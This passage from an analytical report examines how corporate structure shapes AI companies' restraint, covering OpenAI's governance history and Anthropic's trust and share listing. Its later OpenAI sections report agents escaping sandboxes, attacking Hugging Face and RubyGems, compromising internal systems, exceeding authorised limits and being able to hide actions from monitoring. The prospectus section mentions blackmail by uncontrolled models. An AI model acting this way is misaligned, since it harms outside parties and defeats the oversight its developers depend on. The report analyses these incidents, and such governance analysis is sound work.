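The people who vote the fund's shares also have little money at stake. If a manager charges 0.05% a year, stopping the first project would raise the fund's value by $50 million but the manager's fees by only $25,000 a year. Rival funds would gain just as much without paying for a campaign. Roberto Tallarita points out in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023) that directors owe their legal duties to their own company and its shareholders, and generally cannot sacrifice its profits to help other businesses that some of those shareholders own.

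There is some evidence that large funds influence companies' emissions. *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions around the World* (Azar et al., 2021) found that companies tended to reduce emissions after BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three biggest index-fund managers, acquired larger stakes in them. Other differences between the companies could partly explain this, though the study also found that the managers focused their private discussions on large emitters.

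Exxon provided a more public test in 2021. Engine No. 1, a new investment firm with 0.02% of Exxon's shares, proposed four candidates for its board. With votes from the three big fund managers and several public pension funds, it won three of the 12 seats. However, the campaign relied heavily on Exxon's poor returns. The company had lost $22 billion in 2020, and Engine No. 1 argued that it was wasting shareholders' money on expensive oil projects and had no plan for a world that used less oil. An investor who owned only Exxon shares could have agreed, so the vote is weak evidence that universal owners will sacrifice one company's profits to protect their other holdings.

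Exxon later promised to bring emissions from its own operations to net zero by 2050, but the promise doesn't cover the much larger emissions from customers who burn its fuel. It also increased its planned spending on lower-emission projects, then cut it by a third in 2025. Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised energy prices, and Exxon made a record profit of $56 billion in 2022. In 2024 it bought the shale producer Pioneer for about $60 billion. Its output of oil and gas rose from 3.7 million barrels a day in 2021 to about 4.7 million in 2025.

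Fund managers became less willing to press companies about the climate. BlackRock supported 47% of shareholders' environmental and social proposals in the 2021 voting year but 4% in 2024, saying that many had become too prescriptive or unnecessary. In 2024, Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce production, which the managers denied. An agreement among owners to hold back a whole industry can look much like a cartel, even if it is meant to prevent harm.

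### When an industry accepted limits

DuPont's history helps to show which conditions mattered. In the late 1970s it faced regulation at home that its European rivals did not, and it fought further rules. In the early 1980s it stopped developing possible substitutes because it no longer expected regulation. It supported limits only in 1986, when it had promising substitutes, expected strict rules at home and saw a chance to bind its rivals abroad. Frightening evidence helped to bring about this change, as did a powerful government whose own citizens would benefit from limits. The small number of producers made an agreement easier, as it might for AI, but there were also few producers when DuPont was fighting regulation.

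Makers of hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced many CFCs, later behaved in much the same way. These chemicals do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, governments agreed in Kigali to cut their use by more than 80% over about 30 years. Honeywell and Chemours, a company created from DuPont's chemicals business, had already developed replacements, and they lobbied the US Senate to approve the agreement. The Senate, which had never approved the Kyoto Protocol, approved the Kigali agreement in 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

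## OpenAI: nonprofit control and investor money

DuPont accepted limits on CFCs once it expected to profit from them. OpenAI's founders hoped to make such decisions without regard to profit. In December 2015, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others set up a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It had no shareholders, so its directors did not answer to anyone who would profit from faster development.

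### A charity that needed investors

The board held all the formal power, but OpenAI depended on a few donors. They had pledged $1 billion but gave only about $130 million over the following years. In 2017 Musk, the best known of them, wanted control of a proposed for-profit arm. The other founders refused, and he left the board in early 2018.

That April, OpenAI published a charter with an unusual promise. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. But OpenAI would judge when that had happened, and no outsider could enforce the promise.

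In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could take money from investors and give employees a stake. The nonprofit's board controlled this arm. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in it, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI also capped returns at 100 times the amount invested for the first investors, and at a lower multiple for later ones. One of the first investors who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

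A cap like this does little to slow a company down, because investors still want to reach the cap as soon as possible. But it can make an extreme gamble less attractive. Suppose investors can choose between a strategy that is certain to return 50 times their money and one that has a 10% chance of returning 1,000 times their money and otherwise returns nothing. Without a cap, the gamble returns 100 times their money on average, so they prefer it. With a cap of 100 times, it returns only 10 times their money on average, so they prefer the safe strategy. OpenAI's caps may not have stayed low enough to have this effect, however. According to press reports, the company later agreed to raise them by 20% a year from 2025, which would have multiplied them by 38 in twenty years.

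Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. It had no seat on the board, and its licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, which only the board could decide had been reached. But OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers, so the board controlled a company that could not operate without its largest investor.

### The dismissal of Altman

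On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how quickly the board lost control. By Saturday, under pressure from investors and employees, the board reportedly wanted both men back. On Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire them to run a new research lab. That day, nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed too. By Wednesday, Altman was chief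 executive again, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept his seat.

Employees stood to lose a lot of money. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their stakes at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its value earlier that year. Hardly anyone would have paid that price for a company whose staff were leaving. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

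The directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his successor. An employee who resigned alone would have lost a salary and probably changed nothing. Microsoft's offer solved this collective action problem, because the staff could leave together and Microsoft's chief technology officer promised to match their pay. The offer also weakened the board's last threat, to let the company fail. The New York Times reported that Toner had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. But if nearly everyone moved to Microsoft, the same people would continue much the same research without a charity controlling it.

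The episode involved more than a conflict between safety and money. In 2024, a law firm hired by the new board concluded that the old board had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about safety or the pace of development, although OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. The old board had also explained its decision badly. In their letter, employees called the board incompetent and rejected the idea that OpenAI was moving too fast, and many who signed may have sincerely believed this. Their beliefs, loyalty to Altman and financial interests all gave them reason to want him back, so nobody can tell how much each mattered.

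Some of the people most concerned about safety left afterwards. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led a team together on controlling very capable AI, both resigned in May 2024. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor quoted in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), thinks the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

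### The 2025 conversion

Investors soon used their money to change OpenAI's structure. In October 2024, the company raised $6.6 billion on terms that let investors ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, later reserved the right to reduce a planned investment from as much as $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. Investors wanted ordinary shares with no cap on their value.

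At first, OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit also give up control of the company. It dropped this part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. Both officials oversee charities and could have sued to block the deal.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns, though the Foundation will get additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

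The table shows what the nonprofit gained and lost, assuming the old caps entitled investors and employees to the first $500 billion of payouts and the nonprofit to everything above that. It leaves out the Foundation's possible additional shares.

| Total payouts to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of shares |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $0 | $104 billion |
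| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

In this example, the nonprofit does better with shares if OpenAI becomes a very valuable but otherwise ordinary company. It does much worse with them if so much of the world's income goes to AI that most people's work loses its value, which is when people would most need the money. The nonprofit's stake also shrinks whenever OpenAI sells new shares. If it bought none in the $122 billion funding round of March 2026, its stake fell to about 22%.

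California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions to protect the charity's assets, prioritize safety and keep OpenAI in the state. He and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, negotiated conditions under which only the Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to this arrangement.

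These are strong powers, but nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, according to Gioino. If the Foundation tried to stop Altman, it would also face the problem that defeated the old board, because employees can still leave. They have more to lose than in 2023. OpenAI's stock pay was $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Kommersant's *WSJ*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

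Outsiders can do little if the Foundation neglects its duties. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance its public purpose against profit. The public has to rely mainly on the attorneys general.

Musk, who by then ran a rival company, xAI, had sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed the charity he helped to fund. OpenAI denied this and also argued that he had waited too long to sue. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026. The verdict left the new structure in place, but the jury did not have to decide whether that structure could restrain the company. Former directors had testified that Altman misled them, but the verdict did not settle whether they had been right to dismiss him. The attorneys general could still enforce their conditions.

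### Pauses, a shelved model and a delayed listing

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, according to a legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

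Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and six days later began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. This second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

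OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments. The agents found ways to reach the internet and communicate with one another. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses before it resumed training on 1 October.

OpenAI also shelved its plan to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that month. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

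In an interview published on 12 September, Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, and that the safety problems made it an "ill-advised moment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He added that OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure so that it could make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". But Altman might have waited even without the safety problems. In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027, partly because of the listing of Musk's SpaceX, whose shares rose at first and then quickly fell.

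### What OpenAI disclosed late

OpenAI was slow to tell the public about some of the earlier incidents. In May, a group of its agents, probably a separate one, had escaped onto the internet and turned a German website into a message board. Outside researchers revealed this in September and wrote that OpenAI seemed to have known about it, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). OpenAI did not answer questions about the website.

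According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 11 September that its agents had targeted RubyGems, a site that provides services for programmers, a couple of months before the Hugging Face attack. Later that month, it disclosed that agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that California then demanded documents about these and other incidents.

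OpenAI published a technical report on the July attack on Hugging Face and invited two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. But the groups worked from limited data and called their review "brief". OpenAI did not bring in outsiders to examine how agents had compromised its own systems, though some researchers found that compromise more alarming than the attack on Hugging Face.

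In October, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

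On 16 November, about a year after negotiating the terms of the conversion, Bonta sued the company and the Foundation. His complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had disclosed only 27 of them publicly. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

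If these claims are true, much of the harm fell on others. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office objects to making the public pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

The suit could give OpenAI more reason to be careful, though the fines may matter less than the other remedies. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, but other ways of counting could produce a much larger sum. He also wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls unlawful, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

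### How much restraint OpenAI can afford

OpenAI's revenue rose by about half in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, and its operating loss rose to $10.9 billion. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of only $567 million in the same quarter. OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win customers, so a long delay would be expensive for it.

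Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing over eight years. CNBC reported the following February that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in computing spending by 2030. Spread over five years, that would be $120 billion a year, three times OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue.

Investors keep considerable influence, even though the Foundation appoints the board. Amazon committed $50 billion in February 2026, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Amazon and Nvidia also sell the computing power or chips that AI companies need.

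In November, OpenAI raised another $11 billion, about as much as it loses in three months. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reports that the company had sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion but scaled this back as AI shares fell. The round may still grow to $20 billion. OpenAI has postponed its listing, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that it aims to go public in 2027.

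### Conviction, structure or pressure

OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that it had paused in September "at a real competitive cost". It called for shared standards so that more cautious companies would not fall behind. The cost was real, but OpenAI could bear it. Its operating costs in the third quarter were about $20.9 billion, or $227 million a day. If the entire company had stood idle for 11 days, it would have wasted about $2.5 billion, but it kept selling its existing models. The possible loss of ground to rivals is harder to estimate.

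For a company worth $1.25 trillion, $2.5 billion is 0.2% of its value. Owners who cared only about money would accept that cost if the pause reduced the chance of a ruinous accident or a government shutdown by more than 0.2 percentage points. They might also have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that exceeds its authority can harm customers and lead to lawsuits. OpenAI could still release other products, and in October it launched GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for routine work such as processing invoices.

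To its credit, OpenAI stopped training on the day of the September escape, several days before the public learned of it, so it was not simply reacting to headlines about the escape. But more than 15 states and a US senator were already investigating the company by then. When agents escaped in May, nobody outside the company was watching, and OpenAI apparently neither told the public nor stopped training. Public scrutiny is the most obvious difference between the two cases, though by September OpenAI also knew much more about what its agents could do.

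There is less evidence that OpenAI's structure was responsible. The Foundation's safety committee may have influenced these decisions in private, but Altman publicly supported them, so nobody had to overrule him. He has also backed a joint slowdown by the leading companies. Altman's support may reflect sincere concern, and the structure may have made it easier for him to defend the cost to investors. But the Foundation has not yet shown that it could impose such a costly decision on a chief executive who opposed it.

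The day after OpenAI published its essay on limits, Altman told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He also predicted that AI progress would accelerate again in 2027. If OpenAI lists its shares that year, the Foundation may have to decide whether to hold back a model that Altman, his staff and thousands of new shareholders want to release.

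## Anthropic: a trust, controlling founders and a stock listing

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and started the company the following year, hoping to take more care over safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business has been since 2025, but no charity has ever controlled it. In 2023 the founders gave a group of outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the right to choose some of the directors, and it now chooses most of them. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the founders also kept just over half of the votes on ordinary matters. Investors can therefore own most of Anthropic while controlling very little of it. This would allow the company to give up profit for safety, as long as the trustees or the founders want it to.

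### Who votes on what

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to possible shareholders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that the company has five classes of stock and sells only one to the public. The table combines descriptions from NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

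| Class | Holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share on ordinary matters, 49.9% of the total between them | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on ordinary matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |
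| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

Ordinary matters include shareholders' proposals and the election of the directors the Trust does not choose. The single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the votes on these matters, however many new shares Anthropic sells. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Four of the seven can usually direct it, so the chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not control it alone. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes generally divide as the Class A shareholders' votes do.

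The founders lose this power if fewer than three of them remain eligible for 90 days in a row. Anthropic must then wait another 450 days before taking back the Class F share without payment. After that, Class A shareholders elect the directors whom the Trust does not choose. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace all the directors at once.

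The Trust is meant to have five trustees. They have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve for a year at a time and elect their own successors. In January 2026 there were three: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge; and Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist. The trustees do not run the company. They cannot dismiss its chief executive themselves and can only choose directors who might do so.

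### If the Trust's directors want to halt a release

Suppose all seven founders want to release a model that the Trust's directors consider too dangerous. Shareholders do not vote on product releases, so the founders' 50.1% does not settle the question. The board can overrule management and replace Amodei if he refuses to obey.

Before the listing, the Trust elected four of the board's seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Those four could outvote the other three if they agreed, but in early October one of the Trust's seats was vacant. The company's charter at the time let the chief executive, Amodei, break a tie. If the vote had split three to three, he could have released the model unless the Trust filled the empty seat first.

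The Trust's choice of directors also matters. In April, the law scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter listed Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, among the Trust's four directors. By October, loops listed her among the directors elected by ordinary shareholders. If a founder did hold one of the Trust's seats, the Trust's majority would be of little use in a dispute with the founders.

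Founders who lost the board vote could not remove the Trust's directors in an ordinary shareholder vote, because their 50.1% applies only to the other seats. But by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can overrule the Trust together, so the employees could decide whether the halt lasts. Employees vote on such matters with their Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. They could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023 when they defeated their board.

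People who have pledged a lot to charity may care more than their colleagues about harm to the public. But their gifts are in Anthropic stock, so the causes they support also gain when the company does well. If a halt lowered the share price by 5%, an employee who had pledged $5 million in shares would give $250,000 less. Many employees also joined because they trusted the founders' judgment about safety, and they might well trust it more than the judgment of directors who work elsewhere.

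Founders who wanted to hold back a model would find it much easier, because they run the company from day to day and public shareholders could not outvote them. Only the Trust's directors could force them to go ahead, by replacing them with managers who would. Anthropic's structure therefore protects restraint well if the founders want it, but less reliably if they don't.

### The Ben & Jerry's precedent

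Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, examine companies that take investors' money and then let what they call "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to sacrifice for a social mission. The usual criticism is that guardians do too little for the mission, because the company needs investors' money and the guardians gain nothing by resisting investors. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much, harming investors and setting back their own cause.

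They know of only three companies where such guardians have a mission that conflicts sharply with investors' interests: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Foundations control some other large companies, such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk, but those foundations need the profits to fund their charitable work, so they want much the same thing as other shareholders.

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to preserve the ice cream maker's progressive social mission. A separate board could overrule Unilever on that mission and on protecting the brand, while Unilever controlled operations and finance. Most of the directors were independent and chose their own successors. For about two decades, the two sides settled their differences in private.

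In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's right to sell its ice cream. Several US states sold their Unilever investments, some customers boycotted the company, and lawsuits followed in the US and Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022, partly because of the directors' decision, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

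Fried and Reiter see OpenAI's dismissal of Altman as a second failure of the same kind, but two failures are not much evidence about guardians in general. The cost to Unilever is also hard to isolate, because the company upset its investors in early 2022 with a failed £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses. But the comparison points to a real danger that people who choose their own successors may come to hold views nobody expected when the arrangement began, as Unilever discovered after twenty quiet years.

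### The investors' kill switch

Before the listing, Anthropic's structure gave investors a protection that OpenAI's and Ben & Jerry's lacked. A large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers, or presumably abolish it, without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch". Anthropic has not revealed how large the majority had to be.

The size of the required majority matters because the founders also own ordinary shares. In February 2026 each owned slightly less than 2% of the company, for a total of just under 14%. Other investors could use the switch without any founder's support if it required 75% of the shares, but the founders together could block it if it required 90%.

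The Trust's legal designers, John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, defended the arrangement in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) as a "failsafe" that protects stockholders from the trustees' actions. They explained that the required majority would grow over time because the company would need a firmer commitment to its mission as its technology became more powerful. Investors would therefore be most protected while the Trust was new, and the trustees would become harder to remove as their decisions became more important.

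"They don't want their company to fall apart," Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, says of the company in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, published two weeks after Altman's dismissal. But she thought something similar could happen at Anthropic.

Fried and Reiter expect the threat of the switch to make the Trust's directors avoid decisions that most investors would strongly oppose. They doubt that investors would use it if humanity were actually in danger, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government action. They think investors would be more likely to use it against unreasonable directors.

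This is reassuring only if investors and directors agree about the danger. Suppose a release would earn $50 billion, but a disaster would cost the world $1 trillion. Directors who think there is a 10% chance of disaster expect $100 billion of damage, so they want to halt the release. Investors who think the chance is 1% expect $10 billion of damage, so even those who care about everyone affected find the halt unreasonable. The kill switch is most dangerous when the evidence is disputed, as it probably would be before the first AI disaster.

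Critics think the Trust was weak in other ways too. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that outsiders cannot judge the Trust's strength because Anthropic has not published the trust agreement. It adds that some long-standing stockholders have the right to enforce the agreement, though it is unclear what they could make the trustees do. loops found nothing in the charter letting stockholders override the Trust, so any such power had to come from the trust agreement, which was still secret in October.

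The Trust was also slow to use its power. According to AI Lab Watch, in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier charter implies that the Trust's right to elect a majority of the board took full effect in November 2024. But Ewan Kingston, a business ethicist, notes that Anthropic did not announce a Trust-appointed majority until April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. The trustees may have spent those 17 months looking for good candidates, but they did not act as if they needed control urgently.

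Even then, four of the seven directors could not necessarily do everything they wanted. Under the charter that Fried and Reiter read, some decisions could require either the votes of 61% of the directors, when four of seven is only 57%, or the consent of a director whom investors had chosen. A secret agreement with investors listed these decisions. Later in 2026, Anthropic removed this rule from its charter, though loops thinks the agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

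Mowshowitz describes the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The original five trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on how to make AI systems do what people intend, but none of the three trustees in January 2026 had made a career of such work. Experience of running large organisations may help trustees choose capable directors, but it is less likely to help them notice a technical danger the founders have missed. They may therefore depend on the founders to understand the risks.

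If Mowshowitz is right about who can now overrule the Trust, the listing has shifted power from outside investors to the founders and staff. Investors would be likely to override the Trust to protect their profits. The founders' motive would more likely be a belief that their own judgment was better, which threatens safety less if they are careful but just as much if they are wrong.

### The promise to pause

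Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Anthropic dropped this promise when it revised the policy in February 2026. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Fried and Reiter, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause work on a dangerous model if a competitor had released a comparable or better one.

Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped developing AI while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone if only Anthropic stopped. The company still intended to delay a model if it had a clear lead and thought the danger was serious.

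This is a reasonable account of a collective action problem. Suppose five companies contribute equally to a 10% risk of catastrophe, two percentage points each. If Anthropic stops and its rivals pick up four fifths of the work it abandons, the risk falls by only 0.4 points. If its rivals are also less careful, the risk could rise. Fried and Reiter similarly predict that companies without guardians will rush to take any profitable opportunities that Anthropic gives up.

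But a company that cared only about profit could give the same reasons. Anthropic already had well-funded rivals when it made the promise in 2023, but by the time of the revision it had more to lose by keeping it. It had raised $30 billion less than two weeks earlier, at a valuation of $380 billion, and its models were much closer to the level at which it might have had to stop. Since nobody could enforce the promise, one would expect Anthropic to withdraw it once keeping it could become expensive.

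The revision shows that a voluntary policy offers little protection when the company that wrote it can change it. It is not a fair test of the Trust, because the Trust's directors did not yet form a majority of the board.

### What Anthropic told investors

Lawyers write much of a prospectus to protect the company against lawsuits, so it is weak evidence of what managers believe, but Anthropic had some choice about how to describe the dangers of its products. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic only briefly mentioned existential risk, the chance that AI could destroy humanity. The company described most failures to control AI as ordinary technical problems, although it listed blackmail by uncontrolled models among the risks. He thinks Anthropic wanted credit for an important mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

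Anthropic warned investors that it might delay or give up profitable opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. Its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to a draft quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The warning makes it harder for shareholders to complain later if Anthropic chooses safety over profit, but it does not commit the company to doing so.

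According to its prospectus, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but it would support slowing down only if the whole industry took part.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's central business plan as recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to build more capable AI systems that then speed up the next round. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. The company therefore plans to do something that could make AI much harder to control, and gives competition as a reason. This may be an honest description of its position, but it also means that shareholders have invested in a plan that a long halt to AI development would wreck.

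Anthropic's spending commitments push it in the same direction. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company owed about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it could not cancel. These payments, at $45 billion to $64 billion a year, could take most of Anthropic's revenue, which ran at an annual rate of $67 billion in the third quarter. The company needs to keep growing to cover its other costs comfortably. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments higher, at around $800 billion.

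Google and Amazon are to receive $221 billion of this money. They have no general voting rights, but such large contracts may let them influence Anthropic anyway, because it depends on their computers, much as OpenAI depended on Microsoft's in 2023.

Anthropic could, however, easily afford a short delay. At the end of June it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay for two to three years of that computing with no revenue. The founders could not easily argue that a pause of a few weeks would ruin the company.

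### The listing and the six-week delay

Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing on 1 June, according to Fortune (2026), and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The Standard had reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. Because the Trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. It also set up a safety and risk committee, with Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, as its first members.

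On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of building a new model, by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before letting new models help build their successors, which gives researchers time to find faults the models might pass on.

Anthropic can afford the delay. Six weeks of the computing it has agreed to buy costs roughly $5 billion to $7 billion. Even if all that computing stood idle, the loss would be less than 0.5% of $1.5 trillion, and Anthropic can use much of it to serve customers. A founder with a 2% stake would lose no more than $150 million, or about $30 million after giving away the 80% that the founders have pledged. These are small sums for people worth tens of billions. Losing ground to rivals could cost far more, so the delay is stronger evidence of restraint if those rivals did not slow down too.

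Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% that day. The rise does not show that investors reward restraint, because a share's price depends on what investors expected beforehand as well as on what they think of the news. Suppose Anthropic would be worth $100 a share with no delay, $97 with a six-week delay and $80 with a six-month one. If investors thought that no delay and a six-month delay were equally likely, they would pay $90. When the company announced six weeks, the price would rise by almost 8%, to $97, even though investors disliked every week of the delay.

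Investors may also have taken Anthropic's caution as a sign that its latest models were extraordinarily capable, which would make its future products more valuable. Or they may have expected other companies to slow down too, since OpenAI published its call for shared standards on the same day. In that case, they were welcoming the prospect of weaker competition. None of these explanations requires investors to value safety.

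The rise was also so large that the delay is unlikely to explain it on its own. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, 15.9% is nearly $240 billion, more than thirty times the highest estimate of what idle computers would cost. It was only the stock's seventh day of trading, and prices often swing widely in the first days because investors have not yet settled on what a company is worth. Economists who study such announcements usually subtract the movement of the whole market and of similar companies, then compare the remainder with the stock's normal daily changes. After seven days, Anthropic's stock had almost no record of normal changes.

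The listing may still affect how much restraint the company shows. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, but a falling share price makes it harder to raise money and to keep employees who receive much of their pay in stock. Evidence on whether listed companies neglect the long term is mixed. Anthropic's founders are unusually well protected from shareholders, so if they cut safety work to please the market, they will not be able to say they had no choice.

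### A 14-day wait

Anthropic promised to wait 14 days, much less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. He may think that 14 days is the longest the company can wait while its rivals do not have to, in which case the gap is another result of the collective action problem. But it is easy to support a strict law that may never pass. Waiting 30 days voluntarily would have been better evidence of how much he was willing to give up.

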